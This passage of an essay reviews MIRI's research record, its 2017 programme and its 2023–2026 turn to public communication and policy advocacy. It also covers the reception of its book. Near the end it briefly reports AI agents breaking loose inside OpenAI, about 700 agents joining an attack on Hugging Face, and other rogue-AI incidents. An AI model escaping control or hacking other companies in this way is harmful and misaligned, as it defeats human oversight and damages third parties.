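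The advisers considered the work's relevance to AI safety as well as its technical quality. Most did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data.

There are reasons to discount the verdict a little. Open Philanthropy had asked for results that favoured newer staff. MIRI had also predicted that, even if it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed because they would not have time for enough discussion. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such questions longest, was generally the most optimistic. He had also worked with MIRI, so his optimism could reflect either a better understanding or a prior commitment. Open Philanthropy considered giving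 MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000 instead.

MIRI's earlier work as a communicator was part of the funder's case for giving it any money. The funder thought MIRI had played an important role in "publicizing and sharpening" the problem of giving an AI the right values, and informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to the funder's decision to work on AI risk. It also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with it. Even so, the funder was more confident about what MIRI's public work had achieved than about the research that had replaced that work.

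Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's research improved the next year because of logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. The result continued a line of work from MIRI's first workshops, and a leading machine-learning researcher reviewed it very favourably. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance, given its advisers' views, but it now saw a more robust case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

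MIRI also made progress on its 2013 showpiece. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, the wider question behind the Löbian obstacle. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". One employee, giving a personal opinion in the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. This is an insider's judgement, but a review of five recent results could easily miss such a benefit. Neither assessment shows that the mathematics has made any AI system safer.

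### The programme of 2017

In 2017 MIRI began to explore new research directions alongside Agent Foundations (MIRI 2017). It had previously needed mainly an unusual kind of mathematician, but now engineers built software to test the researchers' ideas. The most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers step by step to reduce their errors. MIRI wanted an equally general method that would produce systems people could understand and direct.

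The next year MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares wrote that half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders and took time to explain, and that a better theory of how to direct an AI might also help people build more powerful ones. Researchers had reported that they thought more freely in closed sessions, where they did not have to worry about that risk first. Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including making it harder to recruit researchers, get outside criticism and show donors that the work was worth supporting.

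MIRI was now giving up more outreach than it had in 2013. Its mathematics had then been partly a way to interest academics, but Soares wrote that its research was no longer meant to influence the field at all. He thought most of the research people did out of concern about advanced AI was already outreach. The policy's drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting it earlier. He said it had become workable partly because outreach felt less like MIRI's comparative advantage than it had in the "pre-Puerto-Rico days", before FLI's January 2015 conference for AI researchers in Puerto Rico. Other people's successful outreach had made it easier for MIRI to withdraw from public view.

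In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Progress had been too slow, given how soon they thought human-level AI might arrive. He did not know whether the problem was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and outsiders could not tell because MIRI had published so little of the work. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, over ten times its expenses in 2013, though the programme accounted for only part of this.

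Soares was not judging the mathematics of 2013. Work related to Agent Foundations continued, and MIRI named two new mathematical frameworks as its most interesting public research of 2020. One was Scott Garrabrant's account of how to divide a situation into an agent and its environment. The other, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, was about how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider.

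MIRI came to a harsher view of the whole field, including its own work. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting the older research on a smaller scale, talking to other people who worked on AI risk and writing up its views. According to MIRI (2024), one of the main points of that writing was that neither MIRI nor anyone else had made much progress compared with what was needed. MIRI could still think Agent Foundations had been a sensible bet in 2013, when it expected to have more time.

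On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Although the title was a joke, he was serious in his pessimism, writing that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Jakub Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025).

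## MIRI's return to public communication, 2023–2026

In February 2023, ten months after the "death with dignity" post, Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless. In March he wrote an article for TIME magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new AI training runs. The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing. MIRI changed its strategy that year, and in January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

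### Why MIRI changed course

Malo Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, explained the new plan in a strategy update. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people until humanity understood the technology far better and could keep it away from reckless or malicious users. If they would not yet agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI's communications work was meant to support this policy work.

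MIRI had thought such an agreement so difficult that it put more hope in a technical solution, but by 2024 it had less hope that anyone would find one in time. Its own research push had failed, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

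Meanwhile, the public and policymakers had been "more receptive" to arguments about extinction than MIRI expected. MIRI cited the reactions to the Bankless interview and the TIME article, as well as a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures. Bourgon had also attended a US Senate forum on AI, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI doomsday.

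MIRI caused little of this. The Center for AI Safety published the statement, and MIRI thought the public warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, had been pivotal. It also credited the release of ChatGPT with widening the range of views that people could discuss seriously. The article's week at the top of TIME's website shows that many people opened it, but not how many it persuaded. Still, MIRI mainly needed to know whether people would now listen, and Schumer's question is good evidence that they would, whoever had prompted it. By 2023 anyone with a web browser could talk to a capable AI, which probably reduced the inferential distance that Muehlhauser had failed to overcome ten years earlier.

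Even so, MIRI thought the policy work "very unlikely to save us". It chose this work because everything else looked worse, so the decision depended heavily on its low expectations for research. One reader of the update objected that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the alignment problem, too few to show that the problem was hopeless.

Lisa Thiergart, one of Bourgon's colleagues, also disagreed, and MIRI printed her dissent in a footnote. She accepted that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's "greater comparative advantage" in the longer run. She wanted research that regulators could use, such as on safety standards and how to measure compliance with them. She also thought technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, would do more good with government science advisers and decision-makers at the AI companies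 than philosophical arguments would with the public. She did not expect much regulatory success within one to three years.

MIRI took some of this advice. It set up a Technical Governance Team, which has written about how to monitor the computing power behind advanced AI and drafted an international agreement to halt its development. But MIRI kept the public campaign that Thiergart wanted to make a lower priority.

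### The communications strategy of May 2024

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, explained how MIRI would pursue the halt. Its main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they rely on, especially those with a background in national security. MIRI also wanted to reach the general public, because elected politicians want to please their constituents. It still valued highly technical readers, partly because they would hold its arguments to a high standard.

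In 2013 MIRI had judged outreach by whether it brought in researchers and donors. By the new standard, a voter who never donated might matter more than a generous donor who changed nobody's vote. The new plan also needed politicians to "actually get it", in Duleba's words, though in October 2013 Yudkowsky had doubted that a government could understand the danger from AI at all.

Several people advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She rejected this, partly because many other organisations were already seeking compromises. She wrote that people at those organisations often agreed with MIRI in private but expressed a weaker view in public, so MIRI could be most useful by saying plainly what it believed. MIRI had used similar reasoning in 2013, when it left public outreach to FHI and CSER because they were better placed to do it. Duleba also thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating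 them, and that nothing milder than the full message would persuade governments to take such drastic action.

Open Philanthropy had complained in 2016 that MIRI's undiplomatic manner made AI researchers more dismissive. Duleba did not expect to win over most recognised AI experts, and accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term. A commenter on the January update had warned that if researchers appeared to make progress on alignment, real or not, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings.

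Duleba divided the work into "rock" content, such as books and websites, and "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts. Someone might hear about the danger on a talk show, read MIRI's website or a book, and then follow MIRI online. HPMoR had also brought people to MIRI in stages, but its readers came for a story about Harry Potter, while the new audience would hear about human extinction from the start.

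The strategy ruled out spending on protests and grass-roots campaigning, since other groups were handling those well. It also ruled out trying to make Yudkowsky more famous, because he was already short of time and energy. The first restriction had lapsed by 2026, when MIRI was asking people to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others did the same.

### A slow first year

At the start of 2024, MIRI's communications team had two members. Rob Bensinger had done most of the work alone since 2014, and Duleba had joined full-time only in September 2023. Three more people arrived by the end of April. One of them, Mitchell Howe, wrote *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, which describes a year of false starts. The new website missed its launch dates because of changes in strategy and trouble with web developers, but the biggest difficulty was writing the text. The ideas were sometimes technical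 and had upsetting implications, and MIRI had to explain them to people who were less technical than its usual readers.

The staff agreed about the danger and the need for a halt, but they disagreed about how readers would respond. Senior staff knew the many ways clever readers could misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had taught difficult subjects to more ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. By the spring Duleba thought the disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything. She held long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI risk, and her colleague Joe Rogero tried services for testing messages quickly. By the end of the year they had some new hypotheses, which still needed testing.

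This was the problem of inferential distance, which MIRI had avoided in 2013 by looking for listeners who already knew some of the ideas. But a campaign for the general public has to start from what most people believe. The disagreements of 2024 also cast some doubt on Muehlhauser's diagnosis. If MIRI's staff could not agree on which explanations would work, Muehlhauser could hardly have known from a few conversations at networking events whether the inferential distance was too great or his explanations were poor.

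MIRI was also late in returning to public communication. In 2023 journalists wanted more interviews than it could supply, and by the time it had hired a team, demand had "slackened somewhat". The Less Wrong user robo (2024) argued in *robo's Shortform* that the whole field had made this mistake. In robo's account, the field had tried to stop people from building dangerous AI by researching how to build AI, and had thought it gauche to ask governments for a ban. When the public proved somewhat receptive to regulation, the field was unprepared. MIRI had a communications team of two, which suggests that it was unprepared too.

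### The book and the fundraiser

On 16 September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. The book reached number 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reported that the authors' interviews and appearances had received millions of views, but gave no sales total. It also said producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned.

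Some of this success came from people who already agreed with MIRI. When MIRI (2026) asked supporters to buy tickets for a documentary, *The AI Doc*, it reminded them that without their help the book might never have become a bestseller. MIRI had gained many of those supporters through Less Wrong and HPMoR, so its earlier indirect outreach probably helped this more direct outreach succeed. But the endorsements came from a much wider group, including Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon.

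Reviewers were divided. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent", with examples that did not quite make sense. She said it was not written for people like her, who already knew the debates, and that she could not guess whether newcomers would find it convincing. Kraus thought the book's case depended on three unsettled questions.

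By December 2025 the communications team had grown to about seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach in 2026, more than four times what the whole institute had spent in 2013. The people it hoped to hire included someone to measure how well different messages and arguments worked, which MIRI had not managed to do in 2013.

MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, that December, had a target of $6 million. It brought in $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The total of $3.4 million was a little over half the target, but still the most a MIRI fundraiser had ever raised. About 350 people gave, and the 195 new donors among them provided 38% of the money. The new donors may well have come because of the book, but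 MIRI did not say how they had found the organization. Early in 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together these gifts were almost four times the fundraiser's total, so MIRI's finances are a poor guide to how much popular support it has.

MIRI has since returned to a version of indirect outreach. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that people who come for the other subjects will be more willing to consider its views on the long-term danger. MIRI also kept promoting *The AI Doc*, a film that sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. Its only part in making the film was to let the film-makers interview two of its staff.

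### The "Do Not Accept" campaign

In November 2026 MIRI and the agency Don't Panic launched a short film and petition. The campaign's website, MIRI's *Do not accept* (2026), presents the dangers of AI as terms and conditions that AI companies have signed everyone up to. One reads, "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control." Below it, the site describes an incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MIRI planned to show the film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York.

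In *rcc's Shortform*, the Less Wrong user rcc (2026) doubted that the film would persuade anyone new to the subject. Neither the film nor the website defined superintelligence, and some viewers might confuse the word with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The film also presented superintelligence as a threat to everything people love but didn't explain why. In rcc's view, the film persuaded viewers only that extinction would be bad, which they already believed.

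Caleb Biddulph replied that the word was fairly self-explanatory. He wrote that many people already distrusted AI companies, that films like *The Terminator* had introduced them to the idea that AI might kill everyone, and that they often respond better to an emotional appeal followed by the arguments. rcc agreed about emotional appeals but thought most people's idea of AI came from bad customer-service chatbots, not *The Terminator*. Another commenter, Seth Herd, thought almost any advertising was better than none, because a cause with no advertisements looks like one that few people care about.

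MIRI had been debating the use of emotion for some time. In *Communications in Hard Mode*, Howe wrote that the science should be dispassionate, but suspected that MIRI would need something more human to bring about a global response. rcc's objection is about inferential distance, because the film leaves out the steps between a clever machine and the end of humanity. The website supplies some of those steps, but only to people who visit it. MIRI could find out who is right by asking viewers what they believed before and after seeing the film. Signature counts would not settle this, because people who already agreed with MIRI can sign too.

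### What changed in public opinion and policy

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a mid-September POLITICO poll in which most respondents thought AI could destroy humanity. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. MIRI mainly warns about AI that nobody controls, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others.

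There was a similar majority in 2023, when 76% of American voters told pollsters that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The questions differ, so the figures cannot show whether belief in the danger has risen or fallen since. But they suggest that many people accepted the possibility before MIRI's book or its new communications team existed.

The book had not made AI a priority for many voters. Lakshya Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, more than eight months after the book came out. In it, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

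Concern then rose quickly, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. The most likely cause is events at the AI companies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had helped train large models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Ian Duncan (2026) told readers who had recently begun to worry about AI that Coxon's resignation letter was probably the reason. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Niall Ferguson (2026) cited a headline about a former Anthropic insider telling CNN how AI could kill everyone by 2030.

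MIRI gave a similar explanation, writing that the global conversation had begun after Coxon's resignation, a series of incidents with rogue AI, and calls by AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a retrospective written a year after the book's publication, described AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. MIRI has an interest in claiming credit for the new concern, so its emphasis on other people and events is convincing.

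MIRI may still have helped people understand those events. Duncan, who is hostile to the rationality movement around Less Wrong, described the people now asking for the public's trust on AI as the movement's "alumni". If he is right, Yudkowsky's early writing deserves some of the credit. But that writing also had a drawback that Muehlhauser did not consider in 2014. In the same essay, which has a section called "The gospel according to Harry Potter", Duncan cites the movement's history, including its abuses, as a reason to be wary of the warnings about AI.

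The most direct evidence that MIRI changes minds comes from a talk Soares gave at Harvard. A survey measured the audience's views on existential risk before and after the talk, and MIRI said that, according to the results, the talk had "made waves". Its newsletter gave no figures, and people who choose to attend such a talk are probably more open to persuasion than most. But Muehlhauser had no comparable evidence for the 2013 talks, and MIRI could run similar surveys for its films and articles.

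MIRI now has some access to politicians. Several members of Congress told it that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. But politicians often compliment authors, and MIRI itself wrote that it remained to be seen how much would turn into action. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held an online forum on the existential threat from AI and said there had been "no serious discussion" of it in the Senate. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most American voters said that neither the Trump administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough (quoted in Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). By December no government had agreed to the halt that MIRI wants.

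Other campaigners have also made the idea of a ban more familiar. In October 2025 FLI organised a petition against superintelligence whose signatories included Prince Harry and the rapper will.i.am, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported. MIRI's particular contribution is perhaps its detailed work on what an agreement would contain and how governments could check each other's compliance. Governments would need that work if they ever decided to negotiate an agreement.

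The AI companies have moved further than governments. MIRI told its readers that in June 2026 Anthropic came out in favour of being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, which is close to the "off switch" MIRI had asked for in 2024. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement, and called for common safety standards and for outside evaluators inside the companies. Amodei had known MIRI's case since at least the October 2013 meeting. He called for a slowdown after a summer of incidents, which suggests that the incidents did more than MIRI's arguments to change his mind.
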